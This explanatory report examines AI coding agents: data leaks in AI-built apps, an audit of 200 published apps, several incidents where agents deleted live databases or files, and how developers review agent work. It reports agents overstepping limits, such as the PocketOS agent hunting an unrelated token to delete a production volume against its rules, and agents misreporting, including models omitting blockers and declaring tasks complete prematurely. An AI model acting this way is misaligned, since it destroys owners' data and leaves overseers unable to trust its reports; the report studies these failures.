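Other apps expose data simply because anyone with the address can open the whole app. In May 2026, the Israeli security firm Red Access reported that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*. Some of the tools made new apps public unless the user changed a setting, and search engines had listed many of these apps.

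Axios checked several of the apps itself. One contained internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, and another had a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers. Red Access also found a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients.

The number of apps that exposed sensitive information is uncertain. ProPakistani's *Thousands of AI-Made Apps are Leaking Personal Data Online* (2026), which draws on a report in Wired, counts more than 5,000 apps with little or no protection and says about 40% of them exposed sensitive data. That would be roughly 2,000 apps.

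The platforms objected to the findings. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, pointed out that users choose whether an app is public and can change this with one click. Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public, and that Red Access had withheld the addresses Base44 needed to investigate the rest. These are fair objections to the count, but a hospital is unlikely to have meant to publish its patients' conversations.

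In November, Cyberdine Systems' *Grok Build* reported that anyone could open more than 35,000 apps made with another AI tool, Grok Build, without logging in, and that many contained customer data.

### An audit of 200 published apps

Scans from outside can find open databases but miss most other flaws. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, read the code of published apps as well. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, and removed projects that were tiny, enormous or poorly documented. They kept only those in which AI had made the first commit and written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 apps, nearly all for the web. The median app had about 8,250 lines of code and took just over eight days to develop.

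Of the web apps, 984 were online and open to the public, and Deng and colleagues chose 200 of these at random. They checked each one in several stages:

1. Two coding agents, each with two different sets of security instructions, searched the code for flaws. They produced 11,150 reports.
2. The researchers merged the duplicates and confirmed that AI had introduced each flaw, which left 2,125.
3. Another agent traced whether an attacker could reach the flaw and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. This left 1,287.
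4. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the code and the live site. They kept 1,186 flaws that both considered exploitable.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one of these flaws, and the median among those 182 was six. Deng and colleagues rated 18% of the flaws as critical and another 47% as high severity. The most common kind was broken access control, which affected 64% of the apps, including a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large amount of customer information.

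The remaining flaws seem well established, since the checks ruled out most of the initial reports. But the 91% includes any app with at least one minor flaw, and the study doesn't report how many of the 200 apps held real people's data. An app whose code is public on GitHub may be a student's demonstration with invented users. The share of apps that could harm someone is therefore probably lower than 91%.

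The researchers also worked out how each flaw had come about:

| Cause | Share of flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The app lacked a protection that nobody had asked for | 55.5% | A page displayed text from outside without making it safe |
| The design was good enough only for a demonstration | 14.7% | Login tokens sat in the browser in an easily reversible code |
| A protection covered only part of the app | 9.3% | A new access check left 11 older functions open |
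| A repair weakened security | 8.4% | To get around a login error, the agent added a second login with a fixed password |
| The user had to do a step and didn't | 6.1% | Database backups ended up in a public GitHub project |
| Nobody finished temporary code | 4.2% | The app never checked passwords, and a note said to add this later |

The problem in the top row matches the benchmark results, in which agents rarely protected data unless the request mentioned it. Several of the other problems arise only over a longer project. For instance, the 11 older functions may have seemed fine until the agent added a check that should have covered them too.

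### Which instructions brought the flaws back

Deng and colleagues then recreated the situations in which 70 of the flaws had arisen and gave a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the same task three times. They repeated this with different instructions and models:

| Setup | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request in everyday language | 25.7% |
| The same, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
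| The same, plus a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| The same, plus a request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |
| Short request with a weaker model | 39.5% |
| Short request with a stronger model | 26.2% |

The detailed technical request did worst, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less of its own judgment about security. A junior developer could easily run into this problem if they know enough to specify how the bookings page should work but not enough to say who may read it. This doesn't show that detail is harmful in general, because none of these requests named the missing protection.

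Asking the agent to review its changes barely helped, although Sun and colleagues found that agents could identify most of their own flaws when asked about finished code. The request may work better as a separate step, after the agent says the task is complete. In about a fifth of the runs that reintroduced a flaw, the agent recognized the risk but still delivered the unsafe code, often adding a warning or a comment instead of fixing it.

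The 25.7% figure overstates how much safer newer models have become. The test used flaws that had already occurred once, and agents' output varies between runs, so even the original model would probably have avoided some of them on a second try.

### The missing comparison with people

None of these studies shows whether people would have built safer apps. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of applications, compared with 3.74% in data from OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks web security. But they warn against comparing the figures directly, because the datasets cover different applications and use different methods to find flaws. Four AI searches followed by attacks on the live site will find far more flaws in any app than a routine scan.

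In September 2026, the security firm UpGuard reported on a larger scan of about 300,000 websites that use Supabase. It used each site's public key to ask for a table called "users", and found 16,326 databases that anyone could read, 9,104 of them with personal data, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*. The databases with personal data represent about 3% of the websites, well below the 12% of Lovable projects that Crissy Field's classifier flagged. Lovable's apps may be worse than average, but the different methods may also explain the difference, since UpGuard asked for only one table, while Crissy Field looked at whatever records a site sent.

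*Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard blames apps designed by coding agents for the exposed data. But *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that agents now create 60% of new Supabase databases, so they would account for most new leaks even if they were only as careless as people. People make this mistake too. In O'Reilly's *Avoiding Unwanted Data Manipulation and Undisclosed Exposures*, a writer describes finding a "massive security leak" in a company's app while working on a book about Supabase, and blames sloppy database code.

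A fair test would run the same audit on apps written by people, matched for size, age and purpose. It would still miss part of the effect, because many Lovable users couldn't have built an app without it. Some would instead have kept their customers' details in a spreadsheet that nobody else could open.

### Who is responsible

The argument over responsibility began well before these studies. An entry about Lovable, CVE-2025-48757, has been on the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws, since May 2025. According to the entry, weak row-level security in Lovable up to 15 April 2025 let attackers who had not logged in read or change data in the sites it generated. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) shows that the entry has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 but is labelled "disputed". Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data.

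Lovable responded similarly to the Crissy Field study, calling the leaks an industry-wide problem. Its documentation makes users responsible for ensuring that an app is secure enough for its purpose.

It is sometimes clear who is at fault when an app exposes data. CERT/CC's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* (2026) describes a flaw in Adalo, a platform for building apps without code, that let any logged-in user retrieve the user data of any app on the platform. Adalo was at fault because the apps' makers could do nothing to prevent this. A maker who deliberately publishes an app full of customer records is responsible for exposing them.

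Responsibility for the Lovable leaks is harder to assign. Only the clinic knows who should see its bookings, but the platform's agent wrote the app, and Lovable sells the platform to people who can't be expected to know that row-level security exists. Deng and colleagues call this a mismatch between responsibility and ability, since the user has to answer for the agent's security decisions. Their argument is convincing for the default settings, because a platform can close every new table to strangers without knowing anything about the clinic, but it's weaker for the exact rules about who may see what.

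The clinic may be legally accountable in any case. Cornelißen points out that under European data protection rules, an organization that learns it has exposed personal data may have to report the exposure within 72 hours.

Lovable now runs a quick scan automatically when someone publishes an app, checking for missing access rules, among other things. A more thorough scan runs only if the user starts it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) notes that Lovable's scanning feature uses language models and can also repair the problems it finds. Lovable warns that its scans don't guarantee security. A scan can easily detect that a table has no access rule, but it may miss that "any logged-in user may read bookings" is the wrong rule for a clinic.

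Since 30 October 2026, Supabase has by default blocked browsers from reaching new tables through its standard interface, while existing tables keep the access they had, according to Abbi Labs. This should prevent many accidental leaks in new apps, though it's too early to measure the effect. But a new booking page may fail at first with an access error, and an agent that treats the error as an ordinary bug could open the table to everyone. The agent in Deng and colleagues' audit similarly got around a login error by adding a second login.

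## Outages and deletions linked to assistants with live access

An agent can also do harm without writing flawed code. If the clinic's developer keeps a credential for the live database on the same computer, the agent can delete three months of bookings with one command, and a colleague who reviews the code afterwards will find nothing wrong. Companies and individual developers have reported several such accidents since late 2025.

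### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its live database in about nine seconds. The founder and the hosting company, Railway, have each published an account: Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this chain of events:

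1. The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a test copy of the system, when a credential didn't match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the storage space that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a credential that would let it do so, and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway's API one request to delete the volume. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume at once.
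5. The volume held the live database. Its regular backups disappeared with it.

Crane had created the token to manage the company's web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, but admits that the company made it too easy to create one with more access than the work needed. A single-project token might not have helped much, though, because managing the live site's addresses probably requires access to the live project. Abdelwahab doesn't describe any ordinary token that can change addresses but not delete data.

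*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports instead that the agent found a key for AWS. This is almost certainly a mistake. Smith's article is based on an interview with the head of a company that sells credential security, while Crane and Abdelwahab both print the agent's command, which was sent to Railway.

Two safeguards failed. Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps unless asked. Railway already had a 48-hour delay on deletions made through its website, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately.

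Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation is plausible, but an agent's account of its own choices is much weaker evidence than the command it ran.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he spent the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By Sunday, Railway had restored everything from separate disaster backups it keeps at another site. The recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had spoken to Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Crane wrote his post before the recovery, and it drew more than 6.8 million views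 within days, so many readers may still think the data is gone. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

### A live database in place of a test one

In late July 2026, a developer was using Claude Opus 5 to rework some pages of a personal website. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live Supabase database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own, according to Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

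The agent used Prisma, a common tool for managing databases, to run "prisma migrate diff", which compares two versions of a database's structure. This command may need a *shadow database*, a disposable one in which Prisma rebuilds the structure from the project's records. The company behind Prisma explains that the tool usually creates and deletes this database itself. Many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply the address of a spare database. Prisma then wipes whatever is at that address at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt.

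The agent supplied the address of the live database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then started to rebuild their structure from an outdated set of records. Two tables that those records didn't mention, for blog posts and API keys, disappeared. A few minutes later the agent stopped, told the developer that the database was destroyed, and said it was responsible. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild parts of the site.

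Prisma had already added a safeguard against agents. Its tool recognizes Claude Code, Cursor and several others, and asks for explicit permission before they run "prisma migrate reset", according to Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*. That didn't help here because the agent ran a different command. A list of dangerous commands protects only against those someone thought to include, and few people would include one whose name suggests a comparison. Madden (2026) announces in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 of Prisma has no shadow database.

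The case rests on one developer's Reddit post, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, presents it as that developer's claim rather than as fact. But Prisma confirms that its tool behaves this way, so the account is at least technically sound.

### 48,000 files deleted through linked folders

In September 2026, a coding agent accidentally deleted 48,000 files in an incident that didn't involve a cloud service. A developer had asked it to repair software that analyzes historical data on stock options. The agent did most of the work successfully, and its tasks included rebuilding a testing environment, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The developer had explicitly told it to change only a test copy, Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*.

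Windows has a kind of link called a *junction*, which makes a folder appear in a second place without copying it. Suppose the folder "test/prices" is a junction to "live/prices". Anyone who opens it sees the live files under a test address. Removing only the junction leaves the live files in place, but a program that treats the junction as an ordinary folder and deletes its contents first will delete the live files.

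Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. That is more than 450 files a second, so someone watching the screen would have had little chance to limit the damage. The agent may well have followed its instruction, in the sense that every address it deleted from looked like part of the test copy.

The agent had also damaged, beyond recovery, the records in Git, the program that stores a project's history and usually lets developers restore lost files. Other developers criticized the lack of a copy elsewhere.

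In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that Baude got the files back because Dropbox, an online storage service, had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

### Amazon's dispute over the cause of its outages

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which draws on the newspaper's report, adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers hadn't needed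 the second person's approval normally required for such changes.

In a rebuttal published in February 2026, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The incident affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and only in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts.

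These accounts disagree mostly about what to call the cause, since Amazon's rebuttal doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Kiro couldn't have deleted anything with narrower permissions, which supports Amazon. But an engineer with the same excessive permissions would probably have been less likely to delete a live system in order to change it. Both the permissions and the agent's choice seem to have caused the outage.

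Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production. Peer review can catch mistakes made by people as well as by agents, so the new rule does not necessarily contradict the claim of user error, though The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile.

The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So a second event apparently did occur, and the dispute was over where in the company it happened.

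The argument resumed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. In its second rebuttal, Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies the report in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

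If Amazon's version is right, the March incident was quite different from the one with Kiro, because a person made the change and could have checked the advice first. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it is right, since the newspaper's sources are anonymous, the internal documents aren't public, and Amazon sells Kiro to customers.

### Conditions the cases share

Experienced people had these accidents too. Nolan describes how Claude Code began to destroy a website's live environment, including a database with years of course data, while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update the site. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation unable to distinguish real systems from duplicates to clean up. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and later wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

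| Case | What the agent could use | How it came to change a live system | What the owner got back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | An engineer's permissions, broader than intended | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | The service, after a reported 13 hours |
| Grigorev's website | Control of the live environment | A setup mistake made real systems look like duplicates | The data, with help from AWS |
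| PocketOS | A token for the whole hosting account | It assumed the volume belonged only to the test copy | All the data, within about two days |
| Personal website | The live database | It supplied the live address for a disposable database | Most of the content |
| Stock-options software | Live files on the same computer | It followed links out of the test copy | Not the Git history |

In every case, the agent could do far more than its task required. Such excess access matters more with an agent than with a person, because an agent may try to get around an obstacle that a person would take to a colleague. A developer at PocketOS who found a mismatched credential in staging would have been very unlikely to search unrelated files for another one and use it to delete a volume. Smith reports a similar incident, described by the head of the credential security company, in which an agent told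 to create a sample database for testing found a key to a remote server, copied real customers' personal information from it, and put the data where the whole team could see it. This is weak evidence, because the company where it happened is unnamed and Smith's source sells a remedy, but nothing in the account is technically surprising.

Most of the accidents also began with a mix-up between live and test systems. People make this mistake too, but they often have clues that an agent lacks. The clinic's developer knows that the database with real patients' names is the live one, while an agent may have only two long addresses that differ by a few characters. Keeping both addresses in the same settings file makes them easy to confuse. If the agent has no credential for the live system, the same mistake only produces an error message.

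None of the systems made the agent wait before a step it couldn't undo. Railway's API deleted the volume at once, Prisma wiped the database without a confirmation prompt, and the AWS engineers didn't need a colleague's approval. Written instructions didn't reliably stop the agents either. The agent at PocketOS broke its rules, and the agent in the September case misunderstood which files its rule covered. Crane mentions another Cursor user, who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and watched the agent acknowledge the instruction and then run more commands. A Cursor employee blamed a critical bug in the feature meant to enforce such limits.

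How much data people recovered depended largely on whether copies existed beyond the agent's reach. PocketOS lost its visible backups along with its database, and the September developer's Git history was on the same computer as the files. Railway's off-site backups and Baude's Dropbox versions survived because the agents could not delete them.

Abdelwahab also suggests that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. The July case doesn't fit this, because the agent stopped and reported the damage without being asked, although the tables were already empty by then.

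### Why nobody knows how often this happens

News articles cover accidents that did serious damage. They rarely cover an agent that had the same excessive permissions and did its job, or a deletion that a developer reversed ten minutes later. A collection of cases can therefore show how accidents happen and where someone could have prevented them, but not how likely one is for the clinic's developer or whether juniors have more of them than seniors.

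*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders surveyed in July and August 2026 said their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey was for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) says an independent research firm, Coleman Parkes, carried it out.

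But 81% is the share of organizations with at least one incident, which says very little about the risk of any particular change. Suppose a company makes *n* changes with AI in six months, and each has an independent chance *q* of causing an incident. The chance of at least one incident is then

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If all the companies were alike, very different values of *q* could produce the same 81%:

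| Changes made with AI in six months | Failure rate that gives an 81% chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 61 |
| 1,000 | 1 in about 600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in about 6,000 |

The leaders all worked at large companies in the US and UK with complex, critical software. Such companies make so many changes that most could have had an incident even if each change was quite safe. The question also covered any incident "linked" to AI tools, including ordinary bugs in generated code that a person had deployed. Incidents in which an agent deletes a live database are a much narrower category. There is also no figure to compare with the 81% for incidents linked to changes that people made without AI. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted by Tech Brew, says the right standard for AI code is the human error rate. Amazon says it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it too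 gave no figures for mistakes made with or without them.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data security, including products for AI agents. The larger problem is that total agent use is unknown, so the count can't give an accident rate. Suppose all 188 cases happened in one year in which a million developers each used an agent once every working day. That would be about 250 million uses, or one known accident in 1.3 million. But nobody knows what share of accidents becomes public. If it were only one in a thousand, the true rate would be about one in 1,300 uses, and someone who used an agent every working day would average one accident about every five years.

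Benchmarks record every command, so they can be used to calculate how often serious incidents occur. The InfraBench tests had five, or about one in every 3,300 commands. Those tests involved difficult repairs on test machines, so the rate for routine work on the clinic's website could be much lower.

Hosting companies are in a better position to find out. Railway receives every request to delete a volume and now delays each one by 48 hours, so it could count how many its customers cancel. To compare agents with people, it would also have to know which sent each request, and it can't tell when both use the same token.

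## Review and sign-off by people

Code review is the usual way to catch faults before they reach users. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely, since the developer who asked for it may have read only the agent's summary.

### What a reviewer has to find out

Suppose the clinic wants to email patients a reminder the day before each appointment. The junior developer gives the job to an agent, which writes a short program that runs every morning, finds the next day's bookings and emails each patient. The tests pass. A senior colleague opens the *diff*, a view that marks the lines a change adds or removes, and every line does what it appears to do.

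The senior developer still has to find out what the change is for. The pull request is titled "add reminder emails", which describes the code but not why the clinic wants it. The junior asks the clinic and learns that too many patients miss their appointments, and that the receptionists would like to offer those slots to someone else. So the email needs a link for patients who can't come, and perhaps should go out two days ahead.

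The senior next checks the program's assumptions. It assumes that every patient has an email address, that the server's clock shows the clinic's local time, and that the program runs exactly once a day. If the server restarts at the wrong moment, patients might get the same reminder twice. The senior can test most of these assumptions on a copy of the site, which is usually more reliable than reasoning about them.

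The hardest part of review is noticing what is missing. The clinic keeps cancelled appointments in its database because the accountant needs them, and the program doesn't filter them out, so it will also remind people who have cancelled. The missing filter doesn't appear in the diff. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to know that the clinic keeps these records, which neither the junior developer nor the agent knew. Most of the flaws that Deng and colleagues confirmed in published apps were similar, in that the app lacked a protection nobody had asked for.

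A junior developer who used an agent may understand the program less well than one who wrote it by hand, and so may be less able to answer a reviewer's questions about it. The agent's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 14% said their organization had clear standards for reviewing such code and applied them consistently.

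### How experienced developers oversee agents

Most research on human oversight of AI is theoretical or relies on artificial tasks. In a study published in June 2026, Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers what they do in practice. They interviewed 17 people by video in July and August 2025, for about an hour each, and sorted the answers into themes. Everyone used agents for paid work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more, and only two for three years or less. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the participants, because confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms reluctant to talk.

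The interviews revealed work at four stages:

| Stage | What developers do | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Set limits and write standing instructions, such as a list of things the agent must never delete | They know little about how the agent works, and several feel they have little control over it |
| Planning | Draft a plan with the agent, split up the task, and sometimes write the key lines themselves | They can't tell in advance how much detail the agent needs |
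| While the agent works | Glance at its log and stop it if something looks wrong | Its stated reasons can be wrong, and a correction halfway often fails |
| After it finishes | Read the diff, run tests and ask for repairs | They didn't write the code, there is a lot of it, and every repair may mean reading it all again |

The division into before, during and after a run partly reflects the questions, which asked about each stage. How developers spread their effort across the stages is more informative. They talked most about checking finished work and hardly ever watched an agent while it ran. Several put a lot of work into planning because they expected it to reduce later checking and repairs.

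One participant explained that an agent may leave out a useful feature when a plan has too little detail. If you ask for a route from X to Y with a stop at T, the agent may build exactly that route, while a good program would also let the user set how long to stop. A test of the route would pass even though this setting is missing.

Participants rarely watched their agents, partly because the tasks were small and often lasted a minute or less. Dhanorkar and colleagues warn that longer tasks may need different oversight, and agents' tasks have become much longer since the interviews. One developer noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent "starts doing random things". Another found that further instructions could not correct an agent that had gone wrong, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

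How closely people reviewed the code depended on what it was for. One developer approved every line of code in a large shared system, because colleagues made decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

To get through the rest, the participants used four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming it had followed the plan.
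- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the function names, the list of changed files or the agent's explanations for anything odd. One had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a language this developer hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

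Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to read, which seems fair to the people they interviewed. But interviews can't show how many faults each shortcut lets through. Other evidence suggests that passing tests is a poor guarantee. Kimi-K3's import function passed all 33 of its own checks and still let an attacker run code on the server. One interviewee also gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. That helps with random slips but not with mistakes that agents share, like the password setting that all six agents exposed in Wu and colleagues' test.

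Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably the most dangerous shortcut for junior developers. They know fewer subjects, so they will take this shortcut more often and be less likely to notice when it fails. The study included too few juniors to confirm this.

### Why an agent's own summary is not enough

A reviewer who reads only the plan or the closing summary relies on the agent's own account of its work, which may omit what the reviewer most needs to know. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

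These models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. So a team can't assume that a new model will report its problems more fully just because it behaves better in other ways. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Teams that run the same models in another company's harness may not have those instructions.

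*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports a similar complaint from some early users, who said the models declared tasks complete too soon. OpenAI believes some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

Suppose the clinic's developer asks an agent to move ten years of patient letters out of an old system, and the folder for 2021 is missing. The agent moves the other nine years and reports that the import works. Its tests pass because they compare the new archive only with the folders it found. A reviewer who reads only the summary will approve the change, and a receptionist may discover the gap months later. Counting the letters in the old system and in the new archive would reveal the gap in a few minutes.

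That check works because the number comes from a source other than the agent. The diff, the record of commands and the raw test results are also better evidence than a summary, although the agent may have written the tests. A participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study estimated that an agent is wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

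A summary is still useful for finding where to start reading. Asking the agent what it couldn't do or left out may also help, since the agents in Sun and colleagues' experiments found most of their own flaws when asked but rarely mentioned them otherwise.

### When developers want to be consulted

Developers can also catch mistakes earlier by having the agent ask before it continues. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something was risky or unexpected. *Hedwig* also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints during the task over a single confirmation at the end.

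Thirteen of the 21 people worried about subtle bugs that pass review, which was the most common concern. Twelve feared losing their own understanding of the code, and ten mentioned security flaws. With so few people, the exact numbers mean little, but they fit the interviews. Experienced developers don't want constant interruptions, but they don't fully trust a check at the end.

Asking an agent to check in doesn't guarantee that it will. Shukla and colleagues gave Claude Code two small tasks and a guidance file from an imaginary cautious developer. The file told it to ask before adding public functions or changing a function's *signature*, meaning its name and the inputs it takes. Another AI model judged that these rules required Claude Code to ask about four of the 11 changes. It asked about two and made the other two, both signature changes, without asking.

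Hedwig, the researchers' own agent, uses a developer's past approvals and refusals to learn when to ask for approval. It asked about all four changes that needed approval and two that didn't. When the invented developer was permissive, no questions were necessary, but Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none. This was a single run with invented developers, and Hedwig started with 60 practice decisions, so the result is more an illustration than a comparison.

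An agent's question is only useful if the developer can answer it, and a junior developer may not be able to. For example, Claude Code might ask whether it may change the signature of the function that cancels a booking. A junior might just click "yes" without checking which other programs use that function, which a senior would want to know. Some of the questions that agents ask juniors therefore need to go to a colleague.

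### The sign-off rule reported at Amazon

In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* cited a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, that required a more senior colleague to approve any change a junior or mid-level engineer makes with AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that Amazon had always had code reviews, so the new part would be a separate approval only for work done with AI.

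Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Its published rebuttal also calls reports of new approval requirements false. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* nevertheless presents the additional senior reviews as fact.

The documents that CNBC obtained point to something narrower. Roytburg reports that Treadwell promised in them "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shopping site. The note may have proposed a broad rule that Amazon never put into force, or the newspaper may have read too much into one sentence. Outsiders can't tell, so Amazon isn't reliable evidence that such a rule works, or even that a large company has tried it.

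Sign-off by a senior developer is still worth considering, mainly because seniors know things the code doesn't show, such as the accountant's need for records of cancelled appointments. A junior who doesn't know these things can't tell the agent about them, and may trust the agent where they know least. Sign-off also gives the decision to someone senior enough to refuse, which matters when a client is waiting and the program seems to work. Juniors can also learn from the reviewer's comments. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that teams used to learn how their system fitted together by reading each other's changes.

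But "AI-assisted" is a poor way to decide which changes need approval. Most professional developers now use agents regularly, so the rule would cover nearly everything a junior does, even spelling corrections. It would also miss changes that a junior makes without AI, which can break the booking page too. And it would be hard to enforce, because developers can switch off the marks that agents leave on their commits, and would have a reason to do so if it spared them an extra approval.

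It's unclear how much the rule would have helped in the one March incident that Amazon links to an AI tool. A senior developer might have known that the wiki behind the tool's bad advice was out of date, but one who saw only the finished change might not. Amazon's own account focuses more on how its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have.

### Whether careful review takes too long

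The most common objection to sign-off is that careful review takes nearly as long as writing the code. A reviewer has to work out what the program is for, follow it line by line and imagine what could go wrong, which is most of the thinking needed to write it. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent "quite a bit of time" trying to change a font size in code an agent had written.

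This is sometimes true, but the comparison is misleading if a junior would otherwise have written the code. Suppose a change used to take the junior four hours to write and the senior half an hour to review. With an agent, the junior needs only half an hour, and the review still takes half an hour. The firm's total time falls from four and a half hours to one, even though reviewing the code now takes as long as producing it. But if the junior uses the three and a half hours saved to produce more changes, the senior has more to review.

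For example, if 12 changes arrive each day and each takes 30 minutes to review, the reviews take 6 hours a day. If agents triple the number of changes to 36, the reviews take 18 hours, more than two senior developers could do in full eight-hour days. The seniors would have no time for their own work, and there is nobody more experienced at the firm to review it.

Even a small excess creates a backlog if it lasts. A firm that can review 12 changes a day but receives 14 will have 40 waiting after 20 working days. If the seniors instead review all 36 changes in the 6 hours they have, they have 10 minutes for each. Osmani explains that review used to keep up because a senior could read code faster than a junior could write it, but an agent now writes far faster than anyone can read.

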